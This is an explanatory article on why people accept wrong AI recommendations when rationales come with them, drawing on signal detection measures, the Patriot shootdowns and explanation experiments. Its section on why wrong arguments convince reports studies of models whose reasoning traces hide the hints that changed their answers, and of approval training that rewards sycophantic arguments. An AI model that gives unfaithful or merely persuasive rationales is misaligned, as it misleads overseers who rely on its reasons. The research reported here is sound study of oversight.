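# Natural-language rationales and the acceptance of wrong AI recommendations

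## What it means to accept a wrong recommendation, and how it is measured

Professionals often use artificial intelligence (AI) for advice and make the decision themselves. A program may classify a skin lesion as malignant, predict that a defendant will reoffend or flag a hotel review as fake, and a dermatologist, judge or site moderator then accepts or overrules the result. The program's answer, classification or proposed action is called the recommendation. Systems built on large language models, which generate text, can also attach a rationale, meaning written prose that gives reasons for the recommendation.

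People tend to accept a recommendation more often when reasons come with it, even when the recommendation is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found this for several kinds of explanation. The hope was that rationales would help people catch more mistakes, since a doctor who can read why a program suspects melanoma ought to notice when the reasons are bad, but experiments have mostly not shown this benefit.

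This matters because much AI regulation relies on people to stop the machine's errors. For example, the human oversight provision of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and mentions in particular systems that give recommendations.

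Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief for policymakers, describe it more loosely as over-reliance that persists despite contradictory information. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Accepting a wrong recommendation is what they call an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong cue. They distinguish this from an error of omission, in which a person misses something because the system gave no cue.

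Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Both terms describe what a person does, regardless of motive. A programmer who pastes in generated code with a security hole, an example from *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), has overrelied whatever the programmer felt about the tool. Overreliance can therefore occur without automation bias. Someone who reads a rationale closely, checks its steps and finds the argument good may still accept a wrong answer. That person did weigh the evidence, so a remedy for inattention would not have helped.

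Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. It is the usual argument for having both. If the pair does worse than the AI by itself, the person's veto lowers accuracy, and keeping the veto needs another justification, such as legal responsibility.

### Two acceptance rates

The right-acceptance rate, R, is the share of correct recommendations that people accept. The wrong-acceptance rate, W, is the share of incorrect recommendations that they accept. W measures overreliance, and 1 − R measures underreliance. A perfect overseer would have an R of 100% and a W of 0%, while someone who accepted every recommendation would have 100% for both.

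The acceptance rate for wrong recommendations (W) is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate for right ones (R), and vice versa. If a new display lowers W, people may have become better at spotting errors or just warier of all recommendations, and only R can distinguish the two. If a display raises both R and W, people have become more willing to accept recommendations in general. If it raises R and leaves W unchanged, they have become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

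Real results usually fall somewhere between, with R and W both rising, but by different amounts. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people detect a signal in noise, can be used to divide such a change into its parts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used it to analyse how people take AI advice in *Beyond AI advice*. In this theory, each recommendation looks more or less sound to the person, who accepts those that look sounder than some cutoff. Right recommendations look sounder on average, but some wrong ones look sounder than some right ones.

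Two quantities then describe the person:

d' = z(R) − z(W)

c = −(z(R) + z(W))/2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas assume that the impressions made by right recommendations and by wrong ones follow bell curves of the same width. On that assumption, d' (read "d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, and it measures discrimination. When d' is zero, the person accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often. The position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two averages is c, which measures general readiness to accept. It is negative for someone inclined to say yes and positive for someone inclined to say no. When c is zero, the person accepts wrong recommendations exactly as often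 as they reject right ones.

A fall in c means that people accept recommendations more readily, but it doesn't distinguish between people who find the recommendations more convincing and people who have lowered their standards. If fluent rationales made every recommendation, right or wrong, seem sounder by the same amount, R and W would both rise, c would fall and d' would stay the same. The same changes would occur if the rationales left people's impressions of the recommendations unchanged and people merely lowered their standards.

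### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Many experiments report one main measure, the share of final decisions that are correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 used it. An invented example shows what this measure can miss.

In a hypothetical task with two possible answers, an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. When people see only the recommendation, they accept 80% of the right recommendations (R) and 50% of the wrong ones (W). When a rationale is attached, R rises to 90% and W to 65%.

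| Invented example, per 100 cases | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 13 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 7 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 | 79 |
| All recommendations accepted | 74 | 85 |
| d' | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| c | −0.42 | −0.83 |

Accuracy rises by five points, which most people would report as a success. But wrong acceptances also rise, from 10 to 13 per 100 cases, and people's ability to tell good advice from bad hardly changes. If people had only become more willing to accept recommendations, d' would have stayed at 0.84, and an R of 90% would have meant a W of about 67%, close to the example's 65%.

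The five points are still real. They come from a simple asymmetry: right recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so a general push towards yes does more good than harm. Write p for the AI's accuracy, a for the rise in R and b for the rise in W. In a two-option task, accepting more of the right recommendations adds p × a to the share of correct decisions, and accepting more of the wrong ones subtracts (1 − p) × b. Accuracy therefore improves only if

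p/(1 − p) > b/a

In the example, b/a is 15/10, or 1.5, so the break-even AI accuracy is 60%. Below that, a rationale with the same effect on the same people would make decisions worse. The left-hand side grows quickly as AI accuracy rises. At 95% accuracy it is 19, so a rationale that raised R by one point and W by fifteen would still count as a small gain.

The calculation so far treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which is often untrue. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, b is multiplied by ten, the ratio to beat becomes 15, and the break-even rises to about 94%. At 80% accuracy, the rationale in the example then does harm, raising the total from 116 units (16 wrong rejections plus ten times 10 wrong acceptances) to 138. Having more than two options lowers the break-even, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one. If people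 find the right answer only half the time after rejecting a wrong one, the example's original break-even of 60% falls to about 43%.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that accuracy can rise even when people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If people accept a fixed proportion at random, expected accuracy climbs in a straight line as that proportion grows, reaching the AI's own accuracy when they accept everything. An accuracy gain below that ceiling is therefore no evidence of discernment. Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine two explanations that each lift accuracy from 50% to 60% with an AI that is right 70% of the time. With the first, people accept fewer recommendations, and every one they accept is right. With the second, they accept 90% of recommendations, including every wrong one. W is 0% in the first case and 100%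 in the second, although accuracy is the same.

Accuracy also makes it hard to say whether people rely on the AI too much or too little. The pair in the invented example reaches 79%, one point below the AI alone, and would do better by accepting every recommendation, which suggests underreliance. But 13 of its 21 errors are acceptances of wrong recommendations, which suggests overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out this contradiction in published studies. It disappears when the two problems are described separately. People in the example accept too few recommendations overall for an AI this accurate, if all errors are equally serious, and they are poor at choosing which to reject.

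### Trust, agreement and other misleading measures

Questionnaires about trust in a system measure an attitude that is only loosely tied to what people do. Schoeffer and colleagues note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Someone short of time may follow a system they doubt, and a confident expert may overrule one they trust. Even when trust predicts acceptance, a high rating does not show whether the accepted advice was right. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments collected subjective ratings, and they conclude that such ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

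Raw agreement, the share of all recommendations that people accept, does measure behaviour, but it mixes R and W. In the table it rises from 74% to 85%. An overseer who accepted every right recommendation and a quarter of the wrong ones would also show 85% agreement, but would be correct in 95 cases out of 100 instead of 79. The "switch fraction", which counts how often people change their first answer after seeing the AI's, has the same defect. Each measure appears in eight of the 22 experiments.

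The share of accepted answers that turn out to be wrong is a misleading measure of human vigilance, because it depends heavily on how often the AI is right. In the example, people accept 90% of right recommendations (R) and 65% of wrong ones (W). If those rates stay fixed, about a third of the accepted answers are wrong when the AI is right 60% of the time, but fewer than 4% are wrong when it is right 95% of the time.

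### Counting only the disagreements

R and W also have a weakness. Some people who accept a wrong recommendation would have made the same mistake unaided, so W overstates the influence of the advice. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer et al., 2022) proposed measures that avoid this. The person answers first, then sees the AI's recommendation, then answers again. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where the person was first wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their answer, among those where the person was first right and the AI wrong. The measures leave out cases in which the person's first answer matches the AI's because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, reliance can't be inferred from them.

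Whether people seem reluctant or willing to accept AI advice can depend on which cases are counted. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks from cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, and calculated acceptance rates only for cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and in 20% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right. Those rates give a c of about +0.6, which indicates a tendency to reject advice. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, and people had usually agreed with it from the start. If those who already agreed kept their answers, as Berger and colleagues assume, the same figures imply that people accepted roughly 82% of right recommendations (R) and 55% of wrong ones (W) over all cases. The resulting c is about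 −0.5, which indicates a tendency to accept advice.

Schemmer's measures require people to give a first answer before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the advice arrives, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. This objection is serious for rationales, since a written argument may affect readers differently if they have not yet formed a view. R and W need no first answer, but W includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. Comparing two similar groups that see the same recommendations, one with rationales and one without, removes much of this weakness, because those mistakes appear in both groups and the difference in W is due to the rationales.

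Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally that all these measures judge each acceptance in hindsight, by whether the recommendation proved right. A person who follows a system that is usually better than they are, in a case with no visible warning, has made a reasonable choice even if the answer turns out wrong. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into two losses. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The other, discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. When they reanalysed the law-school reasoning questions from Bansal's experiment, people followed the AI somewhat more often than the ideal decision-maker, but nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss.

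## How a track flag misleads an operator, and how a written argument does

Military crews accepted wrong recommendations from machines long before programs could write reasons for them. An air-defence system classifies each contact on its radar as, for example, friend, hostile or missile. This class, the track flag, appears on the operator's screen as a symbol with no supporting argument. The best-documented cases of crews acting on wrong flags involve the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

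### The Patriot shootdowns

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, and both airmen in the Tornado died. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

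The missing IFF reply added little to the evidence behind the symbol, although it looked like confirmation. The Patriot computer already used the lack of a reply, along with flight profile and other characteristics, to identify hostile missiles. The rest of its evidence was weak. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given what was known about Iraq's weapons.

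The crew could not get most of the other evidence. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. A wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that US Central Command had found no negligence and had concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense".

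A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, thought that this trust in the software would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the 1970s, counts 11 engagements by US units, two of them against friendly aircraft. That is only about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but enemy missiles were so rare that the two mistakes made up 18% of the engagements.

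The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account, one of two. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery reported a missile too. The matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered two launches.

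*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a battery fired. A false missile track then appeared, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

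Hawley says the order amounted to an order to engage, so both accounts may describe the same command and differ over what the officer meant by it. In Central Command's account, people accepted a wrong recommendation, but in Hawley's, nobody accepted one at the last step, because the officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the machine was now making the decision.

The agreement between the batteries may also have deserved less weight than it got. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks ("ghost tracks"). If that happened here, both reports came from the same fault, and the second added almost no evidence. Crews had some reason to be suspicious. A press article in the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter with a Patriot unit who said operators wondered whether the missiles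 on their screens were real.

The Army also had reason to doubt the flags. Hawley writes that operational tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this did not reach operator training or procedures, and users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley names automation bias as a cause and traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information. The Tornado inquiry supports Ding's view, since the Patriot crew lacked most of what they needed to overrule the flag.

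The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This restores the human decision but gives the operator no new evidence. A change in training helps more with the evidence, because crews now learn to query the system about why it classified a track as it did. Even so, Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

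A display can also contribute to a mistake without showing a wrong class. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the ship's IFF system had malfunctioned, its radar coverage was reduced and the watch was changing over. The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and members of the watch team did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return.

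### Automated cues in the laboratory

Inquiries examine only cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often people follow wrong cues. The classic experiments on this used simulated flying. In the first study in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA, 80 students steered a symbol towards a moving target with a joystick while also watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that signalled when a gauge or a map position needed a response. The aid was right for 88 of 100 events, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong prompt for the other six. Skitka had told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

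The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, although they could have caught each one by checking the instruments. They responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events where the aid was right. In the previous section's terms, R was about 94% and W about 65%. The aid still raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown only the gain.

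The students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong prompts even though they thought it was less accurate than it was. They estimated that it gave correct directions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they overestimated its error rate threefold. They were doing a fast, artificial task for course credit, and the size of the effect may not carry over to people whose lives depend on the answer.

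Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so some had apparently supplied their own supporting evidence after acting on the automation.

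A person can follow a wrong cue without looking at the other instruments, look at them without taking in what they show, or notice the contradiction and discount it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains such errors mainly in terms of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency about automation appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment. If so, freeing people's attention or putting the contradicting evidence where they cannot miss it should help. Freeing attention would do little to help someone who has read a written argument closely and been convinced by it.

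### When a convincing argument is evidence

How much a flag or an argument should change someone's mind can be worked out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds, where a belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

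The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Being convinced by an argument is also evidence, and the same rule applies. If an argument convinces people just as often when its conclusion is wrong as when it is right, the ratio is 1, and being convinced should not change the operator's estimate of whether the conclusion is right.

In an invented example, an operator is 80% sure that a contact is hostile. The system flags 90% of hostile contacts and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the probability to 97%. A doctor uses a program that is right 80% of the time. Its rationales convince the doctor in 85% of the cases where it is right and 75% of the cases where it is wrong, so being convinced multiplies the odds that a diagnosis is right by only 1.13 and raises the probability from 80% to 82%.

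| Invented example, starting from 80% | If right | If wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flag appears | 90% | 10% | 9 | 97% |
| An argument convinces | 85% | 75% | 1.13 | 82% |
| A more polished argument convinces | 98% | 96% | 1.02 | 80% |
| A plainer argument convinces | 60% | 20% | 3 | 92% |

A doctor who felt 97% sure after reading a convincing argument would be badly overconfident, since 18% of the diagnoses that come with convincing arguments are wrong. The last two rows show that a more persuasive argument can be weaker evidence. The polished argument convinces nearly everyone but is almost no evidence that the diagnosis is right. The plainer one fails to convince in 40% of the cases where it is right, but it is much stronger evidence when it does convince.

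The rule also applies to the Patriot cases. Starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one contact in about 4,000 were hostile, a flag with a ratio of 9 would leave the chance that a flagged contact was hostile at about 0.2%. For that chance to reach 50%, the system would have to flag fewer than one harmless contact in 4,400. An operator can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence fail independently. Two independent flags, each with a ratio of 9, would raise a belief of 80% to 99.7%. If one fault produces both flags, the second adds nothing and the belief should stay at 97%. Several arguments from one program for the same answer call for the same caution, since one mistake may lie behind all of them.

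### Flag and argument compared

A flag picks one class from a short list, so with four possible classes it can carry at most two bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 200-word rationale carries far more, but most of it may have no bearing on whether the recommendation is right. In the invented example, knowing whether the system raised a flag gives about 0.36 bits of information about whether the recommendation is right, while knowing whether the argument convinced the operator gives less than 0.01.

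People can, at least in principle, learn how often a flag is wrong, because the program applies the same criteria each time and testers can count its mistakes. Testers did find the problem with Patriot, but the crews did not hear of it, and with 11 engagements in the whole war, no crew could have learned the error rate from experience. Testers can also count how often a language model's recommendations are wrong. But they cannot give a single rate for how often its convincing arguments are wrong, because whether an argument convinces depends on the reader as well as the text. A cardiologist may see the flaw in an argument about heart rhythms that would fool a surgeon, but be fooled by one about skin.

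A track flag and a written argument can both cut short the search for other evidence. A flag gives the operator an answer without reasons, so an operator who wants reasons has to check the instruments. Many of Skitka's students did not check them, but nothing on the screen suggested that someone had already weighed the evidence. A written argument can give that impression even when it is one-sided and includes only the evidence that favours its answer. It also suggests which questions to ask, so a reader who checks every point in an argument for pneumonia may find them all correct and never think of a blood clot in the lung.

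A written argument gives an operator much more to check than a track flag does. The operator can check a flag only against evidence from elsewhere, such as an IFF reply or another radar. With an argument, the operator can also check whether the statements are true and the steps follow, and can sometimes look up references. This is the argument's main advantage, if operators make these checks.

The flag and the written argument are also produced differently. The Patriot system applied fixed criteria, so the inquiry board could identify the rule that the Tornado had met and say it was too loose. A language model generates its rationale as text, and it is usually trained partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. The reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.

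### Why a wrong argument convinces

One explanation is that readers mistake fluency for competence. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, argues that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, and that people with no way to verify the advice in their field can do little to judge it. When a person explains a technical subject fluently, that is a fair sign of knowledge, because such fluency is hard to acquire without learning the subject. Language models write equally fluent prose whether or not the answer is right, so fluency no longer helps readers who are used to relying on it.

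A second explanation is that people accept an argument when checking it would take more effort than avoiding the likely mistake seems to be worth. Experimenters have tested this idea by making checking easier or harder. The 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes, which killed 290 people, shows how much a little extra effort can matter. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding writes that the display did not show the rate of change, so operators had to compare altitude readings and do the arithmetic in their heads or on paper, in combat. That is one of several proposed causes, and another is that the system had reassigned the airliner's track number to a different aircraft. A rationale can make checking easier by pointing to the decisive fact, or harder by adding a page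 of claims to verify.

Mosier and Skitka's work suggests that operators may shift responsibility for a decision to the automation. Skitka assumed that they often do, and asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to do so. A written rationale might make this easier, because a page of plausible reasons is a better excuse to give a supervisor or a court than "the system flagged it." If so, people may accept recommendations that they privately doubt.

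Training on human approval could make the problem worse. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train it to give more of the kind they prefer. Okumura cites evidence from Sharma and colleagues that people tend to rate answers that match their expectations above accurate ones, and that models learn this preference. If raters cannot tell a sound argument from a merely convincing one, this training rewards both equally. That would raise the share of wrong answers that come with convincing arguments, and so lower the likelihood ratio.

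Okumura's experiment shows that the reasons a model gives depend on how the question is framed. It gave four models current in 2026 business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. When asked to examine the data academically, the models declined to make a causal claim and explained why in 92% to 100% of replies. When asked for practical advice, they did so in 7% to 18%. Of 200 replies to practical prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or an explanation for it, only one kept the caution. The models were able to give it, and did so in 71% to 100% of cases when briefly asked to reconsider the causal question. An executive who asked only for a recommendation and the reasons for it would have read a confident case that left out the most important objection. Okumura suggests that training for helpfulness is the cause, but the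 experiment did not compare training methods, so it does not test that explanation.

The last explanation is that the reasons in a rationale may not be the ones that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this with reasoning traces, the text that some models generate before they answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. On average, it did in 25% of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, and in 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the problem is general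 and applies at least as much to a rationale written after the answer.

Whether an unfaithful rationale is a bad one depends on what the reader needs from it. A reader who can check every step of a mathematical proof does not need to know how its author came to believe the theorem. Few professional arguments can be checked this way. A doctor who reads a program's three plausible reasons for a diagnosis cannot verify the whole case, and partly relies on how the program weighed them. If the program based its answer on something else, such as a note in the file recording a senior colleague's suspicion, the doctor would want to know, because the program's agreement with the colleague would then be very weak evidence for the diagnosis. The operators in the F/A-18 case may have had similarly weak evidence when two batteries agreed.

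### What an argument can expose

There is a strong case that a wrong argument is easier to catch than a wrong flag. A flag can be wrong without giving any sign of it, but an argument has to support its false conclusion with claims, some of which will be false, irrelevant or inconsistent with each other. Suppose the Patriot display had explained the Tornado's symbol by stating that the object was descending towards the battery, that it had not answered an encrypted IFF query, and that the battery had no unencrypted codes loaded. The crew would have seen that the case rested on a descent and a missing reply, and that they had tried only one of the available codes. Training crews to query a classification has a similar aim.

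A reader can also improve the likelihood ratio for an argument by checking its reasoning, which a bare flag doesn't provide. In the invented example, suppose that the doctor examines every convincing argument and finds a flaw in 40% of those for wrong diagnoses and in 5% of those for right ones. If the doctor finds no flaw, belief in the diagnosis rises to 88% instead of 82%. If the doctor finds one, belief falls to 36%.

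This advantage depends on wrong arguments having flaws that readers can find, and on readers looking for them. But a model that has learned which arguments people approve of may make fewer visible mistakes without giving fewer wrong answers, and a crew with a minute to decide may not read the argument at all. Still, a contradiction is easy to notice, and a reference to a source lets readers check a claim without knowing the subject, so even a hurried reader might catch some errors. Experiments with the public have since tested the effects of contradictions and sources.

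### What the experiments should find

The accounts make different predictions about the acceptance rates R and W and about discrimination (d').

| Account | Effect of adding a rationale | A test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | W falls if the text draws attention to neglected evidence | W rises again when people must do other tasks at the same time |
| Fluency | R and W both rise, d' barely changes | Polishing the prose without changing its content raises both |
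| Cost of checking | W falls only where the text makes checking quicker | A harder-to-check rationale loses the benefit |
| Shifted responsibility | R and W both rise, even without more confidence | Holding people to account lowers W |
| Training on approval | W rises more than R, d' falls | The same model does this more after such training than before |
| Unfaithful reasons | W stays high for errors whose cause the text omits | People catch errors in the written steps but not those with a hidden cause |
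| Exposure | W falls, R holds, d' rises | Gains are largest for people who know the subject and have time |

Several of these could be true at once, and their effects could cancel out. A rationale might expose some errors and lend credibility to others, leaving W unchanged. Fluency and shifted responsibility predict the same rise in R and W, so an experiment has to record people's confidence as well as their decisions to tell them apart. Giving people more time distinguishes fluency from the effort of checking, because people who accept a wrong argument to avoid that effort should then catch more errors, while people who have read it carefully and find it persuasive may go on accepting it.

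## Experiments with AI explanations before language models

Before programs could write convincing prose, experiments on AI explanations usually showed people coloured highlighting on the words that had most influenced a classifier, or a chart of the facts about a loan applicant that had most influenced a prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tabulated 29 tests of whether explanations help people decide. The explanation was a display of influential features like these in 18 of them, and a written rationale in only seven.

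Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations helped, because people who saw an AI's advice with an explanation made better decisions than people working alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight such studies and found that the AI alone was more accurate than either group.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
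| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting the fat content of a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

People judging the hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so agreeing with the AI more often would by itself have raised their accuracy. Under the break-even rule given earlier, if an AI is right 87% of the time, an explanation can raise W by almost seven points for each point it adds to R before accuracy falls.

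An experiment needs a group that sees the advice alone to separate the value of an explanation from the value of the advice. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes a two-choice experiment with such a group. The AI's predictions tended to help, and adding explanations brought no particular further improvement.

### An AI no more accurate than its users

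Bansal and colleagues wanted a test in which copying the AI would not be the best policy, so they made the AI about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or negative, and others did the same with 50 book reviews. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews in both sets. In earlier trials, people working alone had scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. A third group answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a practice book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each question had four options, and the AI answered 65% correctly, against 67% for people in a trial. Participants earned money for every correct answer, and those judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying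 the AI.

About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and the remaining groups saw both of these plus an explanation in one of three styles:

- The top-one display explained only the recommended answer. For reviews it highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier, and for LSAT questions it gave a short written argument.
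- The top-two display also explained the runner-up, so a reader of a positive recommendation saw the most negative words too, in another colour.
- The adaptive display explained both answers when the AI's confidence was below a threshold and only the recommended one when it was above.

For the reviews, another group saw an adaptive display with phrases that one of the researchers had picked. For the LSAT questions, a person wrote all the explanations, because the team found no program that could produce reasonable ones. The practice book explained the right answers, and the researchers cut those explanations to at most two sentences. They then wrote an argument for every other option in the same tone and at the same length. These explanations come closest to the one-sided rationales that language models now write. They made the test hard because wrong recommendations came with arguments as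 polished as those for right ones.

In all three tasks, people working with the AI scored higher than the AI alone or people alone, but no type of explanation helped significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Those who saw the top-one display scored 88%.

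On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, total accuracy did not change because people with the top-one display were more accurate than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the beer reviews and wrong on 8, so if total accuracy stayed the same, W rose about five points for every point that R gained. On the book reviews, the top-one display instead improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5% over the confidence score alone, so W fell.

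Bansal and colleagues suggest that the book reviews differed because most of the AI's mistakes on them were obvious to people. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they noticed the AI's mistakes and stopped following its advice. In a sample of written comments, 30% of book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. The explanation is a guess made after the fact, and each person saw only eight wrong recommendations in a review task and seven in the LSAT task, so one or two memorable mistakes could have had a large effect.

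As its designers hoped, the top-two display reduced agreement with the AI when the AI was unsure. People who saw the case for both answers agreed with it less often than people who saw the case for only one. But rejecting a recommendation is useful only if the person then finds the right answer, and overall accuracy was no different between the top-two and top-one displays. The adaptive display did no better, even with the hand-picked phrases, but more people found it useful. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive display with hand-picked phrases called the AI's help useful, against 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

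Explanations may have had little to add because the confidence score already captured most of the available gain. In each set, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident, and it made seven of its eight mistakes on the other 25. Someone who accepted every confident recommendation on the beer reviews and judged the rest alone, with the 82% accuracy of unaided people, would score about 89%, the same as the group that saw the confidence score. This assumes that reviews that were hard for the AI were no harder than average for people, which is probably a little generous.

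### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) thought that earlier explanations had failed because they did not save people any work. Checking a written argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question, so people who want to save effort have no reason to check the argument rather than do the task themselves or accept the recommendation.

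To test this, they used mazes, which let them vary the two kinds of effort separately. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right about 84% of the time. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to the recommended exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it would see the mistake.

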